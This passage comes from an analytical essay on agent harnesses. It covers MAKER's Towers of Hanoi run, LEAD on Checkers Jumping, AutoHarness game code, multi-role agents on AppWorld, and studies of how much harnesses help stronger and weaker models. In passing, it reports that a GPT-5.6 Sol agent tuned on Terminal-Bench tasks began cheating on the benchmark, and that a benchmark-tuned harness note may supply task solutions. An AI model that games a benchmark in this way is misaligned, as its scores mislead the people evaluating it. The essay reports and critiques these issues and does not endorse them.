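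Voting also requires answers that are easy to compare. Correct Hanoi replies are identical once the harness extracts the move and position, while correct programs for the same problem can look completely different. In *DIANOIA*'s tests, voting over five samples added only 2.0 percentage points on MBPP, a set of short Python problems, and 0.5 on a test of calling software functions. The dental assistant could hardly use exact voting either, because four good emails to the same patient would almost never match word for word.

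### What the prompt gives away

The prompt in the paper's appendix gives the model the complete solving strategy. If the last move did not involve disk 1, the smallest, the model should move disk 1 to the next peg in a fixed circular order. Otherwise, it should make the only legal move that does not involve disk 1. With an even number of disks, repeating this procedure produces the shortest solution.

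Half of the million decisions therefore consist of finding disk 1 and moving it one peg along. In the other half, the model looks at the two pegs without disk 1 and moves the smaller top disk onto the larger one, or onto the empty peg if there is one. The two kinds of move alternate, so the model never has to plan ahead. It also has to write out the new position of all 20 disks correctly, because the harness never recalculates it.

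| Decision | What makes it |
|---|---|
| Which strategy to use | The prompt |
| How to divide the task | The harness |
| Which move the strategy requires now | The model |
| Where the disks are after the move | The model, though the harness rejects a position with missing or repeated disks |
| Which of several replies to accept | The harness, by counting votes |
| When to stop | The harness, after a preset number of moves |

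Meyerson and colleagues distinguish insight (finding a plan) from execution (carrying it out), and say they supplied the plan to test execution alone. They add that models asked to solve the puzzle without being given a strategy most often suggest this one, so the prompt may contain little that a model could not have produced. But a model that can suggest the strategy may not be able to choose to use it, divide it into steps and recognize when the job is finished.

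By the ComtradeBench audit's condition, MAKER supports a claim about execution, because the model makes the decisions that the claim concerns. It does not support a claim about planning. Cognizant describes the system as focused on "flawless execution of a known plan", but its headline calls the achievement million-step "reasoning", which could easily mislead readers.

In a smaller experiment, the model also chose how to divide each problem. Calls to GPT-4.1-mini proposed ways to split a multiplication into two simpler problems, voted on the proposals, solved the parts and combined the results. With enough votes, the system solved every test problem with two five-digit numbers and 95% of those with two six-digit numbers. The harness still fixed the roles, the voting and the maximum number of splits. Multiplication also has a familiar method for breaking it into parts, so it is unclear whether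 this would work on a task without one.

### A few lines of code would do

An ordinary program can solve the puzzle instantly with a loop that runs 1,048,575 times, moving disk 1 on odd-numbered turns and making the only legal move that doesn't involve disk 1 on even-numbered turns. This program is a no-model baseline with a perfect score, and it would cost almost nothing to run. The procedure in the prompt is explicit enough to translate almost directly into code.

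Meyerson and colleagues accept that code can solve the puzzle, but reply that "producing solutions is not the point". They are testing whether a system built on language models can carry out a very long series of dependent steps, and a puzzle with known answers lets them check every step. This is a reasonable defense of the experiment.

The reply is less convincing for their broader claim of a "multi-agent advantage", by which they mean solving a problem that a single agent cannot. They did not test models with access to tools, but a single agent that could run code would only need to write the loop. *When extended reasoning fails*, a set of conference slides, recommends that a model pass a long puzzle to an exact tool once it exceeds roughly 19 to 31 state changes. MAKER's method would be more useful on long tasks whose steps require language ability that code lacks, such as interpreting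 a million patient messages, but on those tasks answers are harder to compare and errors are less likely to be uniform.

### The same method on Checkers Jumping

A 2026 test on another puzzle, Checkers Jumping, shows how much MAKER's success depended on the Towers of Hanoi. The puzzle has a row of 2n + 1 cells, with n red checkers on the left, n blue ones on the right and an empty cell between them. The two colors have to swap sides. A checker can only move forward, by sliding into the empty cell or jumping into it over one checker of the other color. The solution takes n² + 2n moves, which is only 195 for n = 13. As with MAKER, the prompt contained a complete strategy and each call covered one move.

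On both puzzles, dividing the work into single moves worked better than asking for the whole solution at once or letting the model make as many moves as it could before restarting with a fresh context. On the Towers of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, the reasoning model o4-mini had an error rate below 8% on every move, and voting works well when the error rate is consistently low like this.

Checkers Jumping showed a very different pattern, in which o4-mini got most moves right almost every time but, once n reached 12, got a few wrong more than half the time. It usually went wrong when writing down the new position, often dropping one checker from a long row of identical ones. This resembles the copying failures on ComtradeBench. Hanoi disks are easier for a model to track because they have different numbers. Asking o4-mini for 32 votes per move did not solve the problem, since its overall accuracy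 stayed close to its accuracy when it was given the move and only had to write down the result.

The researchers developed a method called Lookahead-Enhanced Atomic Decomposition (LEAD). The harness first has the model predict the next move eight times and accepts the move if all eight predictions agree. If they differ, the harness has the model predict eight moves ahead from the current position and from each of the last few positions before it. Each sequence includes an answer for the disputed move, which counts as one vote, and the harness keeps collecting votes until one answer leads by three.

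Starting earlier can help because a model confused by a position in the prompt may handle the same position more easily as part of a sequence. On its hardest move with n = 15, GPT-5.2 was right half the time when it started from that position, 74% of the time starting one move earlier, and every time starting two moves earlier. The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved.

| Harness | o4-mini, n = 11 | n = 12 | n = 13 | GPT-5.2, n = 13 | n = 14 | n = 15 | n = 16 |
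|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One move per call | 14 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 36 | 0 | 4 |
| One move per call, with voting | 76 | 16 | 0 | 20 | 100 | 0 | 96 |
| LEAD | 100 | 52 | 80 | 100 | 100 | 87 | 100 |

GPT-5.2 with voting solved every puzzle at n = 14, none at n = 15 and nearly all at n = 16. A single move that the model consistently gets wrong could produce this pattern, but a gradual loss of ability on longer tasks would not. MAKER completed over a million moves with a weaker model because there was no move in the Towers of Hanoi that the model consistently got wrong. The number of steps a system completes is therefore a poor measure of how hard the task was.

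The results also complicate the argument for the smallest possible steps. One move per call is best under MAKER's formula because the formula uses the same error rate for every move. When a few moves are much harder than the rest, asking for several moves at once can help overall, even though it adds errors on the easy ones. However, at n = 13, o4-mini used about 1.5 million tokens per attempt with ordinary voting and 7.0 million with LEAD. Giving each checker its own number, as Hanoi disks already have, might prevent many of the copying errors with far fewer tokens, but the researchers left that test for later work.

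## Text games where generated code replaced the model

MAKER's harness left every move to the model. *AutoHarness*, a March 2026 Google DeepMind study by Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues, had a small model write a program for each of 16 one-player text games. The programs then played without calling a model, and their average reward was higher than that of GPT-5.2-High, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 set to reason at length. The study started with the more modest problem that Gemini-2.5-Flash, the cheaper of Google's two main 2025 models, kept making illegal moves.

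### Illegal moves in a chess contest

In August 2025, the Google-owned platform Kaggle had eight language models play chess against each other. According to *Grok 4 Dominates AI Chess Tournament Day 1* (Pinhata, 2025), a model had four attempts to make a legal move and lost the game if all four failed. Kimi K2 lost all four of its games this way, each within eight moves. Flash lost 4–0 to Grok 4.

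Besides these exhibition games, the organizers ran more than 40 matches per pairing to rank the models. Chessdom's *AI models chess rating list published* (2025) quotes them as saying these matches had "no tools, no move validation". Lou and colleagues report that 78% of Flash's losses came from illegal moves. That figure probably covers the ranking games, since Flash's four exhibition losses could not yield 78%.

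*Code Synthesis for Improving Agentic Decision Making* (Murphy, 2026), a set of slides by one of the AutoHarness researchers, reports that 83.98% of Flash's moves in text chess are legal. If errors are independent and the first illegal move loses the game, Flash has a 17% chance of getting through ten moves (0.8398¹⁰). Allowing four attempts per move should nearly solve this, because all four would be illegal only about once in 1,500 moves. Yet illegal moves caused most of Flash's Kaggle losses, which suggests that it misreads certain positions and fails on them repeatedly.

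Code that blocks illegal moves turns some of these defeats into longer games, and the model wins some of them without understanding chess any better. In the talk transcribed in Snorkel AI's *Code World Models and AutoHarness for LLM Agents* (2026), another of the researchers, Carter Wendelken, gives an extreme example. A player that picks legal moves at random sometimes beats a language model, simply because it never makes an illegal one.

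### How the small model wrote the code

The study uses TextArena, a collection of games that present the board as text. For each game, Flash writes two Python functions, one that proposes a move for a given board and one that checks whether a move is legal.

The harness tests each version of the code in ten copies of the game for up to 1,000 steps. A run stops when the code makes an illegal move or crashes. The harness collects up to five failures with their error messages and gives them to Flash, along with the current code and a description of the game. If the checker approved an illegal move, Flash revises both functions. If the checker correctly rejected the move, Flash revises only the function that proposed it.

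A revision can make the code worse, so the harness keeps every version in a tree and chooses which one to revise next by Thompson sampling. For each version, it draws a random value from the range of scores plausible given the results so far, and it picks the version with the highest draw. It often picks versions with a high share of legal moves, but it sometimes picks one with few results, because that version's range of plausible scores is wide. The search ends when every move is legal or time runs out.

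This took an average of 14.5 rounds across the 32 games the researchers later used to compare players. Chess took 64 rounds, and the puzzle Peg Jump took only one. Luck seems to matter as well, since the standard board game Breakthrough took two rounds and a version on a smaller board took 136.

TextArena's chess normally prints all the legal moves below the board. The researchers removed this list, and similar hints from other games, so that the code couldn't copy them. This made the task harder and a better test of writing code, but it also took the hints away from the models that played without a checker. The prompt for those models still required the move to be one of "the valid moves listed in the game information".

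Other game tests keep the list of legal actions. In *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026), twelve models played newly generated betting games and chose from such a list at every turn. The harness had to substitute a random legal action in at most 0.33% of moves, so the scores mostly reflect the models' choices. Results for small models varied. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 0.63 chips per game above the average of the twelve models, level with Gemini 3.1 Pro, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.47 below the average.

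### Three ways to use the code

The two functions can support three kinds of player, which differ in who makes the decisions during a game.

| Form | What the code does | What the model does during play |
|---|---|---|
| Action filter | Proposes a set of legal moves | Ranks them |
| Action verifier | Rejects moves it considers illegal | Proposes each move, and tries again after a rejection |
| Policy | Chooses every move | Nothing |

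Lou and colleagues focus on the verifier and give no results for the filter. The verifier leaves strategy to the model, whereas the filter would stop the model from playing any good move that the code did not propose.

The verifier also gives the model extra attempts. Wendelken says that many of these games normally allow a language model one or two retries after an illegal move, but that the team turned retries off. In the two-player games, a model without the verifier therefore lost at its first illegal move, while Flash with the verifier could try again before submitting a move to the game. Restoring the ordinary retries for the other models would have shown how much of Flash's advantage depended on the generated code.

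### Perfect legality in tests, but not in play

The legality test covered 145 games, every one- and two-player game in TextArena except nine that involve free conversation. In ten new runs of 1,000 steps per game, every move was legal. The paper's abstract therefore states that the harness "prevents all illegal moves".

In actual play, however, Flash with the checker still made illegal moves in seven of the 16 one-player games. The worst was the Fifteen Puzzle, where 3.4% of moves were illegal. When the code played alone, it made no illegal moves in any of the 16 games. This is probably because the legality test, like the building process, used moves the code itself had proposed. A checker can pass such a test and still approve a strange move that only a language model would suggest. Peg Jump's checker, finished after one round, let through illegal moves at a rate of 1.75%.

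Generated code can pass its tests with a rule missing. Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025), several of whom also worked on AutoHarness, had models write a game's complete rules as code, which a search program then used to plan its moves. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) examined code of this kind that matched the real game on every tested move but lacked a tie-break rule. The rule decided 2.5% of randomly played games but about half of the games between competent programs. A program that planned with the incomplete rules scored 40.4% against one with the full rules, compared with 49.5% when both had the full rules.

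If a rule comes up in a share r of random games, the chance that none of N test games includes it is (1 − r)ᴺ. For a rule that comes up once in 1,000 games, that chance is about 90% with 100 test games. Testing a checker on the moves the language model proposes would better predict the checker's performance.

### What the checker added

The researchers ran 40 matches in each of 16 two-player games. Flash with the checker won 56.3% of its matches against Gemini-2.5-Pro, Google's larger model, and lost 38.2%. It won 64.8% of its matches against Flash without the checker.

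The match between the two versions of Flash changes only the harness, so it measures the effect of the checker and its retries. The match against Pro also changes the model. Wendelken says the team also tried AutoHarness with Pro and it worked well, though the benefit may have been greater for Flash. The paper gives no scores for Pro with a checker, so it shows that a small model with a checker can beat a larger one without, but not that the small model would win if both had checkers. It also doesn't report how many wins came from an opponent's illegal move, which would be the most direct test of the legality explanation.

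One-player games give a clearer picture because the paper lists rewards and legality for each game. The highest possible reward is 1.

| Player | Runs per game | Mean reward over 16 games |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, no extended reasoning | 10 | 0.635 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 20 | 0.673 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 20 | 0.707 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash with checker | 20 | 0.745 |
| GPT-5.2-High | 5 | 0.844 |
| Code alone, written by Gemini-2.5-Flash | 20 | 0.870 |

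Two thirds of Flash's gain from the checker came from Peg Jump and Rush Hour, the two games in which it had made the most illegal moves. In Peg Jump, the share of legal moves rose from 68% to 98% and the reward from 0.325 to 0.782. Making more legal moves helped much less when Flash could not solve the puzzle anyway. In the Fifteen Puzzle, the share of legal moves rose from 85% to 97%, but the reward rose only from 0.107 to 0.162.

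Some of the other changes must be due to chance. Flash already made only legal moves in Lights Out without the checker, yet its reward there was 0.110 higher with it. In Bandit, where over 99.7% of its moves were legal with or without the checker, its reward was 0.190 lower with it. Averaging over 16 games reduces the effect of chance, but Flash's lead of 0.038 over Pro could still be partly due to it.

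### Code alone against GPT-5.2-High

The search for code that could play without the model used a different scoring rule. Each version of the code received 0 if it made an illegal move and otherwise 0.5 + 0.5r, where r is the game's reward between 0 and 1. The search ran for up to 256 rounds per game, with an average of 89.4. The average final score was 0.939, which corresponds to a reward of about 0.878 if no moves were illegal. The code earned a similar reward, 0.870, in the evaluation, so its performance did not depend on the particular boards used while Flash was refining it.

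Its lead over GPT-5.2-High is less secure. GPT-5.2-High did better in five games, the code did better in three, and they tied in eight. The code has the higher average because its three wins were mostly large:

| Game | Code alone | GPT-5.2-High |
|---|---|---|
| Peg Jump | 1.000 | 0.429 |
| Fifteen Puzzle | 0.597 | 0.183 |
| 2048 | 0.912 | 0.745 |
| Sokoban | 0.850 | 0.867 |
| Secretary | 0.750 | 0.800 |
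| Minesweeper | 0.940 | 1.000 |
| Blackjack | 0.410 | 0.480 |
| Bandit | 0.459 | 1.000 |

Without Peg Jump, GPT-5.2-High would be slightly ahead, at 0.872 to 0.861. It played that game only five times, and 22% of its moves there were illegal, although it made almost no illegal moves in the other 15 games. The headline result therefore depends on one puzzle, where GPT-5.2-High made the kind of illegal moves the checker was meant to prevent. Giving GPT-5.2-High a checker might well have reversed the ranking.

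The code also had the advantage of preparation, because Flash refined it separately for each game using feedback from many rounds of play, while GPT-5.2-High started each game without practice. The experiments did not test programs written and refined by GPT-5.2-High, which would have been the natural comparison.

The cost saving is more convincing. The runs with the two versions of GPT-5.2 cost about $640, while running the finished code cost almost nothing. This comparison leaves out the many calls to Flash that built the code, but anyone who plays the same game thousands of times pays for those calls only once.

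Gemini-3-Flash, a newer small model, used no generated code and still closed about four fifths of the gap between Gemini-2.5-Flash and the code. Its mean reward on the same games was 0.833, according to Murphy's slides. In chess, Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* reported in February 2026 that Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro had the two highest ratings in Kaggle's ranking.

### Credit for a harness that a model wrote

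The Minesweeper program shows what Flash contributed. It opens near the center, then uses the numbers on the board to work out which cells are safe and which contain mines. It also compares overlapping groups of cells to find safe ones that a single number cannot reveal. If no cell is certainly safe, it picks the one with the lowest estimated risk.

Flash averaged 0.637 when it played Minesweeper directly and 0.686 with a checker that made all its moves legal. The program it wrote to play the game averaged 0.940, so legality can explain only a small part of the improvement. Flash could write a good Minesweeper strategy as code, but did not apply one reliably when choosing one move at a time. The program checks every cell on every turn, while a model can lose the game by skipping or misreading one cell.

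Human programmers wrote the script that nearly tied the best models at data collection, so its score was not evidence of any model's ability. Flash wrote the AutoHarness programs, so their results are evidence of its programming ability. Under the ComtradeBench audit's condition, these results support the claim that Flash can write a good player for a simple game when it has a simulator to test against and many chances to revise. They cannot support the claim that Flash plays better than GPT-5.2-High, because Flash makes no decisions during play.

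The programs also depended on the function templates, prompts and tree search that the researchers supplied, and on TextArena, which identified every illegal move. Comparing Flash's first draft of each program with the final version would show how much the search added. In *CATArena* (Fu, Ding and colleagues, 2025), models wrote programs for games such as chess and bridge, then revised them over several rounds using the match logs and their rivals' code. The quality of a model's first program did not reliably predict how much it would improve, which is a reason to measure first drafts and later gains separately.

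Like the dental practice's mail-sorting rules, the Minesweeper program would need rewriting if the task changed, for example if the game had a new rule. Even a larger board would make its risk estimates less accurate for cells with no numbers next to them, because the program assumes ten mines.

Lou and colleagues tested code alone only in one-player games because games against an opponent are harder to program. A good two-player program has to anticipate the opponent, which often requires searching through possible moves during the game. Tests of earlier models support their caution. In *Can Vibe Coding Beat Graduate CS Students?* (2025), programs competed for delivery contracts, and 33 of the 40 written by models lost to very simple baselines. Students wrote the top five programs. In *CodeClash* (2025), no model beat every program on a ladder of human-written opponents. Current models may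 do much better, but ordinary coding tests might not show it. In *ProxyWar* (2026), two models with comparable scores on such tests won 13.4% and 39.6% of their tournament games.

Models can also improve harnesses for tasks they still perform themselves. In *Self-Harness* (2026), three models, including Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, analyzed their own failures on coding and app-based tasks and proposed small changes to their harnesses. The system accepted a change only if it passed regression tests, which check that what worked before still works. Pass rates rose for every model on all three benchmarks, including on tasks held back from the improvement process. This is stronger evidence of transfer than AutoHarness provides, because AutoHarness built and tested each program on the same game. But each model used the harness it had changed, so the higher pass rates reflect both its skill at building a harness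 and its skill at using one. Giving one model's harness to another would help separate the two.

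## Small models on office and coding tasks, and how the gain changes with model strength

In AutoHarness, the small model's best results came from code that played the games without calling the model. Most office and coding work varies too much for a fixed program to do this, so the model must still make the decisions, and the harness can only help it make better ones. *Three Roles, One Model* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues, 2026) tested such a harness with Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. The harness called the same model in three roles and raised its pass rate on simulated app tasks from 5.4% to 8.9%.

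### One model as agent, summarizer and corrector

The tasks come from AppWorld, a benchmark that simulates nine everyday apps. The agent writes short Python programs that call the apps' functions, such as the one for logging in, and reads the results. It solves a task only if the apps end up in the required state.

McClendon and colleagues first had GPT-4o sort the plain agent's failures by cause. Login problems accounted for 28%, planning errors for 26%, and wrong function arguments for 18%. These causes were often connected. The model would call a function without reading its documentation, guess at the arguments when the call failed, and fill its context with failed guesses. Eventually it would lose track of the login token, the string of characters that proved it had logged in, and have to log in again.

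Each role in the new harness deals with part of this problem:

| Role | When the harness calls it | What it sees | What it returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarizer | When the history passes 24,000 characters or 6,000 tokens | The history so far | A shorter history, with login tokens and app data copied exactly |
| Main agent | At every step | The history, shortened if necessary, and the latest output | A program to run |
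| Corrector | At every step, before the program runs | The program, documentation for the functions it uses, and the last result if the previous step failed | A diagnosis and a corrected program |

The corrector does not see the history, so it cannot adopt the main agent's mistaken assumptions. If it is unsure of a fix, its instructions require it to look up the documentation, which the main agent kept failing to do. The model still makes every decision about the task.

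### Six more tasks out of 168

The researchers limited themselves to one graphics card with 24 GB of memory. At full precision, the model left room for a context of only 12,000 tokens, while a version compressed to 4 bits per parameter left room for 32,000. The table gives the number of tasks solved.

| Difficulty | Full precision, agent alone | Full precision, three roles | Compressed, agent alone | Compressed, agent and corrector | Compressed, three roles |
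|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (57 tasks) | 9 | 15 | 3 | 7 | 8 |
| Medium (48) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Hard (63) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| All (168) | 9 (5.4%) | 15 (8.9%) | 5 (3.0%) | 8 (4.8%) | 10 (5.9%) |

The paper describes this as roughly double the performance, but the gain is six tasks in one setting and five in the other. Even if the three-role agent solved every task the plain agent solved plus six more, a standard paired test would give p = 0.03. If it failed one task the plain agent solved and solved seven the plain agent failed, p would rise to 0.07.

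At full precision, the whole gain came from easy tasks. On hard ones, the corrector sometimes replaced a real login token with an invented placeholder because it had no access to the history containing the real one. With the compressed model, the roles reduced failures caused by wrong arguments from 29 to 15, while planning failures rose from 43 to 54. McClendon and colleagues reasonably conclude that fixing the clerical mistakes exposed an existing weakness in planning.

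The test tasks may have influenced the design. The paper says the failure analysis used AppWorld's training tasks, but the table of results describes 163 failures on the test set, which is exactly how many tasks the compressed model failed there.

The three-role agent also scored higher than DeepSeek-Coder 33B, a model four times as large that had scored 7.1% in AppWorld's original evaluation. McClendon and colleagues acknowledge that the difference, about three tasks, is not statistically significant. The larger model also ran without the three roles. In the original evaluation, Llama-3-70B scored 20.8%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 33.2% and GPT-4o 48.8%.

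The plain agent makes one model call per step, while the new harness makes two, or three when the history is long. The paper doesn't report the total number of calls for either agent, or any results for a plain agent that uses as many calls as the harness by making extra attempts.

Another team reports that the same model, Qwen3-8B, solved 14.97% of AppWorld tasks on average over four attempts, without any added memory. McClendon and colleagues attribute the difference from their own 5.4% to the multiple attempts. Multiple attempts would raise the share of tasks solved at least once, but averaging over them does not raise the expected score. Something else in the setup probably lowered their baseline, by more than the three roles raised it.

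### GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini on Terminal-Bench

A stronger small model achieved a more impressive score in a simpler harness. Barakhov's *How Far Can a Small Coding Model Go With a Better Harness?* tests GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands. The agent attempted each task five times and passed 61.6% of the 445 runs. The 436 runs with a recorded cost came to $27, or about six cents each. In May 2026 this score placed the agent 41st on the public leaderboard, among entries that used GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro.

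Barakhov started from a sample agent published by OpenAI. To edit a file, the model quotes an existing line to mark the place, but its quotation matched the file exactly only about 80% of the time. One of the most useful changes was to ignore differences in spacing at the ends of a line, which eliminated almost all of these failures. The new harness also resumes after a dropped connection, shortens long command output, warns the model when it is running out of steps, and prompts it once if it stalls after an error.

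Barakhov removed at least as much as he added. He dropped an earlier version's separate planning model, which misjudged about one task in five. It often wrongly classified a task as needing no file editing, and the main model then left the files unchanged. He also removed the tools for listing and reading files, because the model could already do both with ordinary commands.

The harness also gives the model knowledge it may lack. At the start of each task, a short model call chooses notes from a folder covering technical subjects, and the harness adds them to the instructions. One note gives the setting that a password-cracking program needs for a certain type of archive. Barakhov describes the notes as general, but Terminal-Bench includes password-cracking tasks, so this note could supply part of a solution.

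Barakhov also developed the harness on the benchmark, removing parts that did not help there. Because the agent scored 61.6% with a harness on the same tasks used to develop it, it might do worse on new ones. Self-Harness avoided this problem by holding some tasks back.

How much the harness contributed is also unknown. Barakhov did not run the same model in the original sample agent, or remove the changes one at a time over the full set of runs. The neighboring leaderboard entries used different models and harnesses. The run does show that a cheap model can reach this score with the right harness. The agent still failed 27 tasks in all five runs, for reasons that ranged from losing track of a long software build to refusing to download a video.

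Leaderboard comparisons also go out of date quickly. By August 2026, *Sol loves to cheat* (jumploops, 2026) had reported 94% on version 2.1 of the benchmark with the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol. That harness was also built using benchmark tasks, and its developer later found the model starting to cheat.

### Ten runs with a strong model and ten with a cheap one

Jain (2026), in *Are Harnesses Worth the Cost?*, made the comparison that Barakhov's run lacks. He had coding agents build the same web service repeatedly, with and without what he calls a behavioral harness. The harness gave an ordinary coding agent exact specifications of the service's interfaces, worked examples, and tests it could run as it worked. Jain then checked each finished service with a separate set of 178 tests that the agents never saw, and accepted it only if it passed all of them.

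GPT-6 Sol, the stronger model, succeeded in all ten runs without the extra layer and all ten with it. The layer multiplied its token use by 10.5 and raised the average cost of a run from $0.41 to $2.68. GPT-6 Luna, the cheaper model, succeeded in three runs out of ten without the layer and all ten with it. Chance alone would rarely produce a difference that large (p = 0.003 by Fisher's exact test). Luna with the layer cost $0.27 per run, a third less than Sol without it.

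Luna's failed attempts passed 94.8% of the functional checks, according to *Harnesses pay where models vary* (2026), a commentary written by an AI agent called Foma. In one, the service looked for its password under a slightly wrong name. In others, it returned the wrong error code after a delay. If Jain had given partial credit, Luna would have averaged about 96% without the layer, and the gain would have been about four points instead of 70. Both figures are fair, but the 70-point gain counts only attempts that passed every check, which matters because a service that looks for its password in the wrong place does not work, however many other checks it passes.

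Jain founded Specmatic, which makes tools for testing software against interface specifications, so he had a commercial interest in the extra layer doing well. However, he reported the unfavorable result for Sol prominently. The experiment covers only one service, and it combines better information with repeated testing, so it cannot show which helped Luna.

It also leaves open why Sol gained nothing. Sol had no failures for the layer to prevent, so it might have gained as much as Luna on a harder job. Even on this job, a small gain is possible, since a model that succeeds 74% of the time would succeed ten times in a row in about one experiment in 20. Price was also not a reliable guide to which models needed help. In exploratory runs, Gemini 3.8 Flash, another inexpensive model, completed the service unaided on its first try.

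### Harness-Bench and the weaker models

Practitioners often think that weaker models benefit more from harnesses. In his column *Fragments* (2026), the software writer Martin Fowler reports that attention to harnesses "allows weaker models to be useful", but he declines to predict whether better models will make harnesses unnecessary. *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) provides broader evidence from ten models run in seven harnesses on 274 office and software tasks. Each task has several parts, and an agent earns credit for every part it completes. The table shows six of the ten models.

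| Model | Price per million input tokens | Average score | Worst harness | Best harness | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $4.00 | 70.7 | 66.5 | 73.1 | 6.6 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | $0.15 | 67.7 | 64.8 | 69.9 | 5.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.20 | 67.5 | 64.5 | 69.5 | 5.0 |
| Kimi K3 | $3.00 | 66.0 | 60.0 | 69.5 | 9.5 |
| Gemma-4-31B | Run locally | 57.2 | 52.2 | 59.6 | 7.4 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Run locally | 52.8 | 25.9 | 65.1 | 39.2 |

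Models with higher average scores varied less between harnesses. The rank correlation was −0.76, where −1 would mean that a higher average always went with less variation. The variation had little relation to price. Luna costs a twentieth as much as Sol and had the smallest gap between harnesses of all ten models.

Part of the correlation comes from measuring strength by average score. Very bad results in one or two harnesses both lower a model's average and increase its variation. Qwen is the clearest case, since its best score is close to those of much more expensive models. Ranking the models by their best score instead weakens the correlation to between −0.5 and −0.6, which is not conclusive with only ten models.

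Qwen scored low in the Goose harness because it tried to call a file-reading tool that Goose does not have. Goose omits the tool because a model can read text files with a terminal command, as the other models did. In 261 runs that the researchers inspected, Qwen made 69 calls to tools that did not exist, and 68 of them were attempts to read a file. OpenCode, the harness in which Qwen did best, has the file-reading tool that Qwen tried to call.

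The pattern also changes with the measure. When only fully completed tasks count, Sol's results vary by 9.1 points between harnesses, while those of Gemma, a much weaker model, vary by only 5.1. Results for GLM-5.3, one of the stronger models, vary by 13.5. Yao and colleagues ran each combination of model and harness once, so some of this variation is noise.

### A ceiling, or a model that needs less help

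A harness could help strong models less for two reasons. Their scores may leave little room for improvement, since a model that already solves 97% of the tasks can gain at most three percentage points. They may also do the harness's job themselves, for example by reading the documentation before calling a function or testing their own work without a reminder.

A simple formula separates the two. Let f be the share of tasks that the model fails in the less effective harness, and r the share of those failures that the better harness removes. The gain in score is then:

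G = f × r

A ceiling shrinks f and leaves r about the same, whereas r shrinks if the model has taken over the harness's job. In Jain's experiment, f was 0.7 and r was 1 for Luna. For Sol, f was zero, so r is undefined and the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

On the 642 coding tasks of *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, a ceiling explains much of the difference between models. One of the three harnesses, mini-swe-agent, has little more than a loop and a single tool for running commands. Pi and OpenCode add tools for reading, searching and editing files.

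| Model | mini-swe-agent | Pi | OpenCode | Largest gap (points) | Failures removed, worst to best (r) | Hard tasks solved, of 51 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% | 0.9 | 21% | 43, 44, 44 |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% | 1.7 | 42% | 45, 41, 45 |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% | 7.5 | 47% | 29, 21, 32 |

Inkling, the weakest of the three models, has a gap more than four times as large as Kimi's because it had far more failures to remove, 102 against Kimi's 26. Moving from the worst harness to the best removed almost the same share of both models' failures. GLM looks less dependent on its harness. It had some room to improve, but it left seven or eight of the hard tasks unsolved in every harness. These shares are rough because they come from single runs and compare the best and worst of three results.

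Ramp, a financial software company, ran models both in their developers' own harnesses and in a generic one with only a command-line tool. *Smart models probably don't need their own harness* (micjm, 2026) compares the results for 13 models with their scores on a general index of model strength. A ceiling does not explain these data. The table shows the three models that lost most in the generic harness and the three that lost least.

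| Model | General strength | Generic harness | Own harness | Gain from own harness (points) | Failures removed (r) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 | 62 | 73.0% | 73.4% | 0.4 | 1% |
| Opus 5.5 | 52 | 71.2% | 67.8% | −3.4 | None |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 42 | 60.6% | 70.4% | 9.8 | 25% |
| Muse Wonder | 41 | 57.8% | 58.6% | 0.8 | 2% |
| Grok 4.7 | 35 | 55.4% | 64.4% | 9.0 | 20% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 21 | 42.6% | 52.4% | 9.8 | 17% |

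Fable 5.2 failed 27% of the tasks in the generic harness, so it had room to improve, but its own harness barely improved its results. This fits the idea that the strongest models benefit less from a harness, although the remaining tasks may also have been too hard for any harness to help.

However, strength is a poor predictor of how much an individual model loses in the generic harness. Across all 13 models, strength explained about 30% of the variation in the loss (p = 0.051). Terra and Muse Wonder are almost equal on the index, yet Terra lost 9.8 points and Muse Wonder lost 0.8. Terra and Luna, both from OpenAI, differ greatly in strength but lost the same amount.

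Training might explain this better than strength does. Barakhov notes that OpenAI trains its Codex models on a particular format for editing files. A model trained with certain tools could do worse without them, however strong it is. Ramp's figures are not enough to test this, because each model's own harness differs from the generic one in many ways.

### Stronger models that gained more

In some tests, however, stronger models gain more from a harness. Synopticon Research's *Harness Effect* (2026) compares Claude models on CORE-Bench Hard, 45 tasks that require reproducing the results of scientific papers from their code. Moving from a generic harness to Anthropic's Claude Code raised Claude Sonnet 4's score by 17.8 points, the newer Sonnet 4.5's by 24.4, and Opus 4.5's by 35.6. The move also removed a larger share of Sonnet 4.5's failures (39%) than of Sonnet 4's (25%). A strong model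 also gained greatly from a harness on ARC-AGI-3's puzzle games.

These gains are easier to understand if they depend on a model's strength relative to the task. The three roles did not help Qwen3-8B on AppWorld's hard tasks, because it could not plan well enough to benefit from cleaner function calls. Jain's extra layer did not measurably help Sol, which could already do the tasks. Luna's strength was between these two extremes, and it gained the most. On a difficult benchmark, a newer model may be just entering that middle range, so its gain rises with strength before eventually falling.

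Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Fit*, found that two leading models did better in different harnesses. On 63 difficult command-line tasks, Claude Opus 5 solved 57% in OpenHands and 30% in Pi, while GPT-6 Astra solved 49% in OpenHands and 60% in Pi. Both models are strong, and neither came close to solving every task, so general strength cannot explain why Pi suited only one of them.

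Weaker models do not always vary much between harnesses either. Vats and Golev tested two relatively cheap models, Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5, and only the largest difference they found was clearly distinguishable from chance.

### Evidence that would separate the explanations

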